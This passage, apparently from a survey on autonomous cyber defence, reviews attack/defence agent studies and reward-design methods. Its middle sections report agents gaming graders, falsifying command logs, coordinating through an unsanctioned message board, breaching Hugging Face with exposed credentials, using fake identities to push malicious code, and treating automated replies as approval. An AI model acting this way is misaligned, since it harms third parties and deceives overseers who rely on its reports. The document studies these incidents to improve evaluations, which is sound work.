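| The same, and no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% |

Patching succeeded significantly more often than initial access (p = 0.019), but success rates under the two stricter definitions did not differ significantly from the rate for initial access. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the defender's advantage disappears under realistic conditions and that the two roles are near parity. The fall from 54.3% to 23.9% is a useful finding, but the comparison with attack is much weaker. Blue agents often broke services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

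Patching a flaw and breaking into a machine are different kinds of event. The blue agent started with full administrator access to the machine it was defending, while the red agent had only a network address. One patch counted as a success even if other flaws remained. Red agents got into 8 of the 25 patched machines and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones, so a patch by this definition is weak evidence that the machine was safe. These counts don't show that patching was useless, since some patches may have come after the break-in, and a machine with an obvious flaw is easier both to patch and to break into.

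The study tightened its definition of successful defence twice but kept its loosest definition of successful attack. Only six deployments captured a user flag (13.0%) and one captured a root flag (2.2%). If a successful attack requires full control of the machine, complete defence succeeds seven times as often as attack. Comparing two of these rates can therefore favour either role, depending on the definitions chosen.

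A non-significant difference also does not show that two rates are equal. The confidence interval for initial access minus patching with full availability runs from -13.6 to +22.3 percentage points, and the interval for initial access minus complete defence runs from -3.6 to +29.7. The sample is too small to establish parity, since both intervals include a large advantage for attack and the first also includes a sizeable one for defence.

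The sample is also effectively smaller than 46 deployments, because the two teams in each match faced the same machine and their results tend to be correlated. Balassone and colleagues treated the deployments as independent and argue that this is the cautious choice. But a permutation test on their published results that treats each match as one unit gives a p-value of about 0.05 for patching versus access, up from 0.019. This test does not account for the four machines that each appeared in two matches.

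Another problem with complete defence is that it depends on the attacker. Red failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, including 16 that blue hadn't patched, so red might have failed anyway in some of the seven complete defences. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that in a few cases they couldn't tell whether a break-in failed because the defence worked or because the attacker was incompetent or inactive. A list of each machine's flaws would have helped, but the platform didn't provide one.

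People also intervened during the matches, redirecting agents that had lost focus and steering red agents away from a networking tool that CAI handled badly. The two teams should have been evenly matched, yet Team 2 won nine of the 11 decisive matches. This could be luck, since equal teams would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. But the researchers didn't randomise or alternate the order in which they set up the agents, and Team 1 used about 36% more input text.

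The first two of the paper's seven authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt CAI, so its interpretation of the results deserves close scrutiny. However, the counts in the published match table reproduce the reported rates.

### Later benchmarks

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), also from Alias Robotics, includes attack and defence contests in a larger set of tests. Models succeeded about 70% of the time on questions about security knowledge but only 20% to 40% of the time in these contests. Matching the model better to the software that runs it changed results by a factor of up to 2.6. That is larger than the gap between patching and initial access in the 23 matches, so a comparison of attack and defence using one model and agent may not hold for another pairing.

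Results also vary between runs under identical conditions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that single runs are an unreliable guide to what an attacking agent can do. Most machines in the 23 matches appeared only once.

Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model by 2026 standards. Newer models have finished whole cyber ranges, so they might turn far more break-ins into flags within 15 minutes. They might also patch without breaking services, and the 2025 results are no basis for predicting which effect would be larger. Nobody can rerun the matches in their original form because Hack The Box closed that part of its platform in June 2025.

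*ACEA* (2026) describes a newer arena for matches between red and blue systems, although the target is a language model that the attacker tries to make leak information, not a network service. Its scoring is meant to measure how strong an attack was even when the defence blocked it. Evaluators could measure this on ordinary machines by running each red agent a second time against an undefended copy. Blue probably deserves the credit if the agent breaks into the copy but not the defended machine, whereas a failure against both gives almost no evidence about the defender.

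## Scoring shortcuts and out-of-scope actions by language-model agents

A blue agent in a cyber gym chooses from a fixed list of actions, and none of these can normally reach the code that computes its reward. A language-model agent can usually run any command its machine allows. It gets its goal as written instructions, and a program called a grader checks the result, often by comparing the flag the agent submits with the correct one. The instructions rarely list everything the agent must leave alone, because a human tester would know most of it without being told.

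A gym agent learns from the rewards its reward function returns, including those caused by bugs. A language model under evaluation usually receives no score while it works, and instead acts on tendencies from its earlier training and any conclusions it has drawn about the grader, which can be false.

### Four cases to keep apart

An agent can pass a test in an unexpected way without breaking a rule. In AISI's Zero Energy range, a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. According to Help Net Security, AISI had given the models only the objective. A real intruder would have used the same opening, so this was an unintended but allowed solution.

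In an attack on the grader, the agent tampers with the check or extracts the answer from the system that runs the test, and can pass without doing the task. An out-of-scope action affects a system that the agent has no authority to touch. The grader may not detect such an action, because the flag is the same string whether or not the agent went through a third party's server to get it.

The fourth case is a false claim of success, in which the agent reports work it hasn't done. This changes the score only if the grader relies on the report. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair broken business software, then measured whether the software worked under fresh traffic. They report that these checks reject claims of repairs that never happened. Graders that accept a written diagnosis are more vulnerable to false claims. They also cite ORCA-bench, a benchmark on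 which the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

| Case | Does the agent break a limit? | Is a pass reliable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unintended but allowed solution | No | Yes, but it may measure a different skill |
| Attack on the grader | Yes | No |
| Action outside scope | Yes | Sometimes, but it hides the violation |
| False claim of success | Not necessarily | Only if the grader tests the result itself |

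Published figures often combine some of these cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut. This definition covers attacks on the grader and out-of-scope actions, but not unexpected solutions that the rules allow or false reports on their own.

### How often models try

AISI applied this definition to its flag-based security tasks, using a language model to review the record of each run. It hadn't prompted any model to cheat, but every model tried to in some runs. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably not due to chance, but the differences among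 the three OpenAI models could be.

These rates include only detected attempts, so they are lower bounds on how often agents tried to cheat, and they don't measure how often cheating worked. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat.

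When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was only somewhat helpful for identifying cheating, because it often didn't mention it. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### One evaluation, three results

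Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, faced this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on general software tasks. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
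| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

An example with invented numbers shows how one set of runs can give such different results. In ten attempts at tasks of the same length, a model succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times, and passes by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if they count as successes. Suppose the success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, and the way cheats are scored shifts it by the same amount at every length. Counting cheats as successes instead of failures then adds 40 points, so the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time doubles four times, becoming 16 times as long. METR's highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about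 24.

Counting cheats as failures measures how often the model completes tasks by permitted means, while counting them as successes measures its ability to pass by any means. The first method may understate the model's skill, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, the discarded runs are the hard ones, and the remaining runs make the model look better than it is. A single figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how cheating was scored. Undetected cheating would inflate the 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures, but not the 270-hour one, which already counts cheats as successes.

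### The Hugging Face attack

The most thoroughly examined case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability and present a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it from July 7, 2026. The agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability and that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability.

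Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on July 8 an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents eventually used the repository as a message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

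Agents worked out within hours how the benchmark generated its flags. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting one. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. To fool this imagined grader, some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others looked for ways to falsify their own records or find out how the grader worked.

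The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there. On July 10, one of them found working credentials left exposed online, and by early on July 12 the group had reached private repositories and database records. About 700 agents took part. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

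METR judges that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the grader, not stealing answers. This fits what the agents already knew, since they could produce flags and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. The attack was out of scope and was part of an attempt to defeat the grader. If the agents had staged a convincing flag capture, that would also have been a false claim.

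At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained falsified records of commands. All the examples METR found were small tests, and wherever it saw agents explain the tampering, they aimed to deceive an automated grader they imagined, not people. The agents made some progress towards a general method for defeating this grader, but METR saw none succeed by July 13.

Believing that the grader was stricter than it was didn't keep the agents to the intended method. They tried to defeat the stricter check too, and some of the damage came from those attempts. But the real check tested only for the flag and would have passed agents that had exploited nothing, so removing the stricter rule would have hidden the problem without solving it.

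METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove confidential material, although METR states that the report discloses any removals important to its conclusions. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and METR couldn't rule out that this analysis was misleading. Other copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model made up the rest.

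### Real targets in AISI's own tests

Later that month AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. A person caught the code and refused to approve it. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm.

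AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block misuse. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, therefore found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets. Internet access made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why they happened in 10 runs and not in the other 112, which had the same access.

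Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. This difference may mean less than its size suggests because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the recorded actions came from a single sustained effort.

Four incidents at Anthropic are harder to classify. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude's actions reached real systems outside the authorised scope, but an agent going only by the instructions could reasonably have thought those systems were part of the exercise.

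### A test of scope itself

After these incidents, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether it would do the same. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains, the prompt asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, and the cyber classifiers were off. Other language models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra interacted with, including the internet, so no action could reach a real system.

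AISI recorded whether each model completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

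If Astra and Sol had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol 3. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the runs were independent. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the gap doesn't show that Astra is nearly five times as willing to attack. AISI did find a higher rate of unsanctioned activity more generally.

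Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

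AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. The 29.2% figure overstates the risk if Astra treated the attack as harmless fiction, and understates it if Astra behaved better because it suspected a test. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

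OpenAI's safety overview, by contrast, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, adds that Astra fabricated completed work much less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests.

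Both sets of results can be right. Most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's scenarios required hacking and included tempting targets outside the permitted ones. A model could therefore behave better on average but worse in AISI's scenarios. AISI's result is more relevant to someone choosing a penetration-testing agent, although the public version has classifiers meant to block this activity.

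### Training, instructions or a broken test

Broken tests contributed to some of these incidents. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym usually had impossible tasks. In some of the AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within scope. On another AISI task that was accidentally impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

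AISI also saw out-of-scope actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so a broken test isn't necessary for the behaviour. It is unknown how much a broken test raises the rate. METR's transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so they can't show how often agents with solvable tasks looked for shortcuts. A direct test would be to give the same model matched tasks, make half of them impossible, and compare the rates.

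Unclear instructions explain the Anthropic incidents well, where the instructions were false, and partly explain AISI's July incident, where nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents with underspecified instructions overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Those figures show how common the problem is when limits are vague, but measuring the effect of wording requires running the same tasks with clear limits.

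AISI's second set of instructions for Astra comes closest to such a comparison. The published summary doesn't give a rate, but the word "occasionally" suggests that clearer wording reduced the attacks without eliminating them. The Hugging Face case is further evidence that ambiguous instructions aren't the whole explanation. The agents had an explicit rule about which vulnerability to use, discussed it at length, and worked for days to get around it.

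The remaining explanation is that training taught the models to pursue a passing result by whatever means worked. If a grader rewards shortcuts during training, a model will tend to learn them and may also take shortcuts on new tasks. Models behaved differently under the same test conditions, which points to a cause in the models themselves. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating rates, and concludes that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour.

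The Hugging Face case also hints that training shaped the agents' behavior. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. One of its researchers told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The agents also tried to falsify their recorded actions but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning. METR raises the possibility that they had learned that graders ignore reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, but they might have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper instead.

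None of this shows that a particular reward caused the behaviour, because models also differ in their training data, skill and safety training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs, but METR's work on the Hugging Face attack did not cover that question. Answering it would mean testing versions of one model from before and after a training run, or repeating the run with the shortcut closed. Outside researchers can vary the instructions and repair the tasks themselves, but they need the developer's cooperation for either test.

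## Other ways to specify and check the objective

Language-model agents get their goal in words, but blue agents in cyber gyms mostly learn from a hand-written sum of penalties. The designer has to decide how heavily to penalize intrusions relative to interruptions, often without a good reason for the number. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem.

In an invented example, policy A lets red hold machines for 2 host-steps per episode and restores machines 12 times. Policy B allows 8 host-steps and restores once. If the reward function deducts 1 point for each compromised host-step and $c$ points for each restore, A loses $2 + 12c$ points and B loses $8 + c$. A scores higher when $c$ is below 6/11, or about 0.55.

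| Method | What the designer supplies | Which policy wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | A cost per restore | A below 0.55, B above |
| Hard constraint | A limit on restores | B for limits from 1 to 11, A from 12 |
| Separate objectives | Nothing until after training | The operator chooses |
| Strict priority | An order of importance | A if security comes first, B if restores do |
| Learned reward | Records of expert choices | Whichever fits those choices |
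| Language-model draft | A description of the goal | Depends on the draft |

### Hard constraints

A limit of five restores per episode allows only B. With this constraint, the designer doesn't need an exchange rate. The limit doesn't have to be precise here, since any number from 1 to 11 gives the same result, but the designer still has to justify it, because a limit of 12 would select A. A limit of zero would rule out both policies, and the designer might not discover that until after training.

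A common training method penalizes breaking the limit and adjusts the penalty automatically. The penalty rises while the agent restores too often and falls while it stays under the limit. If the limit applies to the average over many episodes, the agent can follow A in 4 of every 11 episodes and B in the other 7, averaging exactly five restores and about 5.8 compromised host-steps. The penalty settles at 6/11, where A and B are equally good, so the limit reintroduces the exchange rate.

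An average limit also permits 12 restores in a single episode. To prevent that, a designer could disable the restore action after its fifth use, but blue would then have no way to evict a sixth intruder with root access.

Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, apply constraints to a service that runs as copies on several machines, or nodes. The service works correctly as long as no more than $f$ nodes are compromised or crashed. A controller on each node uses alerts to estimate the probability that an attacker has compromised the node, and resets it when that probability passes a threshold. A limit on the time between resets guards against intruders who trigger no alerts. A central controller decides when to add nodes, minimizing cost while keeping average availability above a chosen level. If up to $k$ nodes may reset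 at once, the system needs at least $2f + 1 + k$ nodes, so it needs four to tolerate one compromised or crashed node while another resets.

Hammar and Stadler prove that the best strategies have this threshold form. In tests with ten types of intrusion on an emulated network, they report higher availability and lower cost than with existing intrusion-tolerant systems. Their model assumes that intrusions strike nodes independently, so each node should run different software. A single exploit that worked on every node would undermine the availability guarantee. The node controllers still weigh the cost of a reset against its security benefit, so the limits replace only some of the weights in the objective.

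### Several objectives kept apart

A designer who can't justify a weight or a limit can postpone the choice. The gym instead returns a separate reward for each objective, and training produces a set of policies with different trade-offs. The useful ones are on the Pareto front, where improving on one objective means getting worse on another. A and B would both be on it.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues tested this on an enlarged CAGE Challenge 2 network with 512-step episodes. The two objectives were the standard set of penalties and user access, measured by the number of ports a simulated user could reach on a randomly chosen machine. They used a version of PPO that estimates the return on each objective separately, then combines the estimates with weights fixed before training. They trained one policy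 for each of 11 weightings, and each took about four hours. The table shows three of them, assuming that the paper's appendix lists the results in order of weight.

| Weight on security | Weight on access | Security return | Access return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | -687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | -1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 | 1 | -4,577 | 5,498 |

Moving from the top row to the middle one gains about 5 points of access for each point of security lost, while moving from the middle to the bottom gains only 0.2. An operator who saw these results would probably choose something near the middle, without first having to decide how much access a point of security is worth.

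Keeping the objectives separate doesn't help if one of them is a bad proxy. Blue can raise the access score by starting new services, which it does in CAGE Challenge 2 by placing decoys. Some of the extra access may therefore be open ports that no user needs.

Weighted sums can also miss useful policies. Suppose policy C has 6 compromised host-steps and 8 restores. Neither A nor B beats C on both counts, but no value of $c$ makes C the best of the three, because it beats A only when $c$ is above 1 and B only when $c$ is below about 0.29. A limit of eight restores per episode would select C. O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried Chebyshev weighting, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result and can find policies like C. Some of the resulting policies were slightly better, but more of them clustered at the extremes.

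A single Pareto-conditioned network was intended to replace the set of 11 policies. It takes the desired returns as an input, so an operator could change priorities by requesting different returns. The network trained for 48 hours, about as long as all 11 policies together, but different requests typically produced the same returns. The method can't distinguish a lucky episode from a skilful one, which is a serious weakness when both the attacker and the users behave randomly.

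*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* changes an agent's priorities without retraining it. The method mixes the action probabilities of a trained agent with those of a second policy that favours protecting chosen servers:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o)$$

The experiments used a modified CAGE Challenge 2 network with critical servers that the standard reward ignores. The adaptive version sets $\alpha$ to 1 when blue observes that red has hit one of those servers, and to 0 otherwise. In the table, the goal is availability, and damage is a weighted score for harm to the critical servers, where lower is better. Episodes lasted 200 steps on the smaller network and 400 on the larger one.

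| Agent | Damage, 16 hosts | Standard return, 16 hosts | Damage, 46 hosts | Standard return, 46 hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only monitors | 0.61 | -3,199 | 0.56 | -8,343 |
| Trained on standard reward | 0.61 | -588 | 0.59 | -2,102 |
| Trained with a large availability bonus | 0.01 | -1,146 | 0.48 | -2,974 |
| Adaptive mixing | 0.08 | -1,842 | 0.08 | -11,206 |

The paper concludes that reward shaping fails on larger networks while adaptive mixing keeps working, and the damage scores for availability support this. When the goal was confidentiality, however, the agent trained with a bonus did almost as well as the adaptive one on 46 hosts, at 0.32 compared with 0.31. On the larger network, the adaptive agent's standard return was also worse than that of an agent that took no defensive action. An operator who changed the priority during an attack might not expect to lose so much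 elsewhere.

### Strict priorities

Designers can rank the objectives instead of setting weights or limits. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that seeks the highest return on the top objective and uses the next objective only to choose among policies that achieve it. Unlike setting a constraint, ranking doesn't require designers to know in advance what level of security is attainable.

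One of the paper's algorithms estimates the value of each action separately for every objective. In each state, it discards actions that fall more than a tolerance $\tau$ below the best on the top objective, then applies the same test to the next objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that this finds the right policy under certain conditions. The agent has to keep trying every action in every state, and $\tau$ has to be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values. Designers generally can't know that difference beforehand. With a larger tolerance, the final policy can fall short on the top objective by as much as $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the shortfall could reach 10 points.

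A strict ranking is probably a poor fit for network defence. Many restores reduce the risk of compromise at least slightly, so an agent that ranked security first would carry them out no matter how much work they interrupted, while one that ranked availability first would hardly restore anything. A larger tolerance could prevent both problems, but the designer would have to choose it as carefully as they would choose a penalty.

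There is little evidence on lexicographic methods from cyber defence. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried one, but it ran slowly and had not matched the returns of their weighted PPO agents by the time they submitted the paper. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that agents trained with earlier methods could fail to reach the goal state. It proposes improvements and demonstrates them on general benchmark problems.

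### Rewards learned from people's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with records of what people did in different situations and looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train an agent on that reward. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward of the form

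$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is 1 if the state and action have a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. The reward is still a weighted sum, but the method infers the weights by picking the reward that is most probable given the observed behaviour and some prior assumptions.

Each choice reveals only a little about the weights. An expert who prefers A to B shows that $c$ is below 0.55. If the same expert refuses to make ten extra restores to prevent three compromised host-steps, $c$ must be above 0.3. Any value between 0.3 and 0.55 fits both choices. Experts also make mistakes, and one who restores machines too often out of habit could pass that habit on to the agent.

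Most of the cyber research tries to learn what attackers want rather than what defenders value. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) proposes learning rewards from the Tularosa Study, a dataset of cyber experts' behavior. In the simulations of *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the defender learns the attacker's intent during the attack. Attackers received less reward against this defender than against one trained with an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method. But the simulated attacker also gained whatever the defender lost by blocking it, so the experiment doesn't cover a thief who is indifferent to those losses. Learned attacker rewards could make red agents more realistic, but they are not evidence that blue agents can learn a security team's priorities from its past decisions.

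### Rewards drafted by a language model

Asking a language model for a reward table is much quicker than collecting expert decisions. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the Cyberwheel simulator and its existing expert-written rewards. They asked it to make the blue agent "more proactive", then for a second version in which placing a decoy still carried a penalty.

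| Blue action | Expert table | First draft | Second draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | -5, then -1 per step | -5, then -1 per step |
| Place a decoy | -20 | +20, then +2 per step | -5, then -0.5 per step |
| Remove a decoy | -1 | -10, then -2 per step | -10 |

The first draft shows why someone needs to check the model's work. Blue would earn about 220 points for placing a decoy at the start of a 100-step episode, even if red never touched it, while an impact by red, the most serious event in the expert table, is worth only 50.

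The model also wrote tables for an "aggressive" and a "stealthy" attacker, but these changed only the rewards attached to red's actions, and red followed the same script every time. The experiment therefore compared nine reward functions against one attacker on a 15-host network. Mukherjee and colleagues ran 50 evaluation episodes for each combination. The table shows how many steps passed before red's first impact in at least 95% of episodes, so higher is better.

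| Red's table | Expert blue table | First draft | Second draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the expert blue table against an ordinary attacker and switching to the second draft against a stealthy or aggressive one. Their results don't support switching, because the attacker's behaviour never changed. If the differences are real, blue should always use the combination that scored 18. Even that is uncertain, since the 95% figure depends on the two or three episodes in which red was fastest. The experiment shows that a language model can draft a usable reward, at least when people revise the request. The model didn't see how its rewards performed, and the paper leaves that feedback for future work.

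In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) give the language model a smaller role. They keep the gym's own penalties and periodically show Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recent cases in which red had spread to a new host. The model recommends an action for each host, such as restoring it. The learning agent receives a bonus of up to 0.01 if it chose a recommended action in one of these cases. After training, the agent runs without the language model.

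Unlike potential-based bonuses, these don't cancel out, but their small size limits the damage from bad advice. They can add at most 1 point over 100 steps, so if they are on the same scale as the gym's penalties, the best policy under the altered reward can score at most 1 point lower under the original reward. The table gives average scores after 300,000 training steps.

| Challenge and attacker | With advice | PPO alone | Best potential-based shaping |
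| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAGE 1, B-line | -22.3 | -25.9 | -34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | -9.7 | -27.7 | -18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | -17.9 | -21.5 | -24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | -28.6 | -30.4 | -34.2 |

The advice helped most early in training. For comparison, when Bates and colleagues retrained the winning CAGE Challenge 2 design in 2023, it scored -16.0 and -17.0 against these attackers, but it trained for 75,000 episodes and these agents trained for about 3,000.

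It is unclear how much of the gain came from the language model. When the model didn't mention a host that red had just reached, the method gave the full bonus for restoring it. A useful control would give that bonus for every such restore without consulting a model, but Martinez and colleagues don't report one. The comparison with potential-based shaping is also uneven, because the model's summaries used a breakdown of the gym's penalties to identify compromised hosts, while the potential used only blue's observations.

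### The 2026 guidance

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Hicks and colleagues, offers guidance on designing rewards and simulators. The paper is based on an online workshop held in November 2025 with 25 experts from universities, industry and government. In each of three sessions, participants wrote answers on a shared whiteboard and then discussed them. The organisers sorted the notes by theme, and participants could add to the paper afterwards.

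The guidance recommends that designers justify and document the reward. It also recommends simple and preferably sparse rewards, provided that the agent can reach the rewarded states. If sparse rewards make learning difficult, designers can train agents on small networks first and then move to larger ones.

Most of this is expert judgement. The paper reports no new experiments and doesn't give the number of participants who agreed with each recommendation. Experiments by Bates and colleagues do support the preference for sparse rewards, but Bates and Hicks worked on both the experiments and the guidance, so the workshop isn't independent confirmation. Documenting the reasons for a reward takes little effort and is hard to object to, whereas the advice on sparsity applies mainly to episodes that start with a clean network. The guidance assumes a single numerical reward, so it doesn't help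 a designer choose between a penalty and a constraint.

### Checks outside the reward

Whatever the objective, evaluators need evidence about the agent that doesn't depend on that objective. A log of actions is the easiest to get. Simply counting the logged actions is enough to reveal an agent that restores constantly, as the MiniCAGE agents did. In CAGE Challenge 4, the log has to separate orders sent from actions executed, which is one of the disclosures that Rice and colleagues ask for.

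*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a web tool that makes such records easier to read. For each step of training in CAGE Challenge 2, the tool stores the reward, both sides' actions, the network as blue perceives it, and the network's true state. Users can plot the sequence of blue's actions in an episode or the share of each action type, which helps them spot an agent that repeats itself or has stopped using most of its available actions.

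They can also compare what blue observes with the true state of the network at any step. This distinguishes two failures that may produce the same score. If red holds a server that looks clean to blue, blue needs better detection. If blue can see the intruder but leaves it there, the reward or the training is a more likely cause.

The tool works only after training has finished, and it supports two learning algorithms. Tholl and colleagues don't report testing whether developers find faults faster with it. Charts of single episodes can miss rare failures, so evaluators still need counts over many episodes.

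Testing on an emulated network can reveal simulator errors that the simulator's own logs can't. An emulated network runs real software on virtual machines, so it can show that a restore takes longer than expected or that an alert never arrives. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a simulator's observations, actions, state changes and rewards against emulation or a real system. They cite NASimEmu, which lets the same agent run in a simulator and an emulator. They also describe a UK government programme that had some success moving an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to virtual machines and hardware, though this took considerable engineering.

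Evaluators who launch the attacks themselves can record which machines red holds, so they could compute the ground truth score on an emulated network too. Hammar and Stadler tested their controllers in emulation and published a dataset of 6,400 intrusion traces. The studies of separate objectives and language-model rewards used only simulators, where programmers had chosen the effects of restores and decoys. An emulated trial could measure how long each restore keeps users from their work, which would help a security team decide whether five restores are too many.
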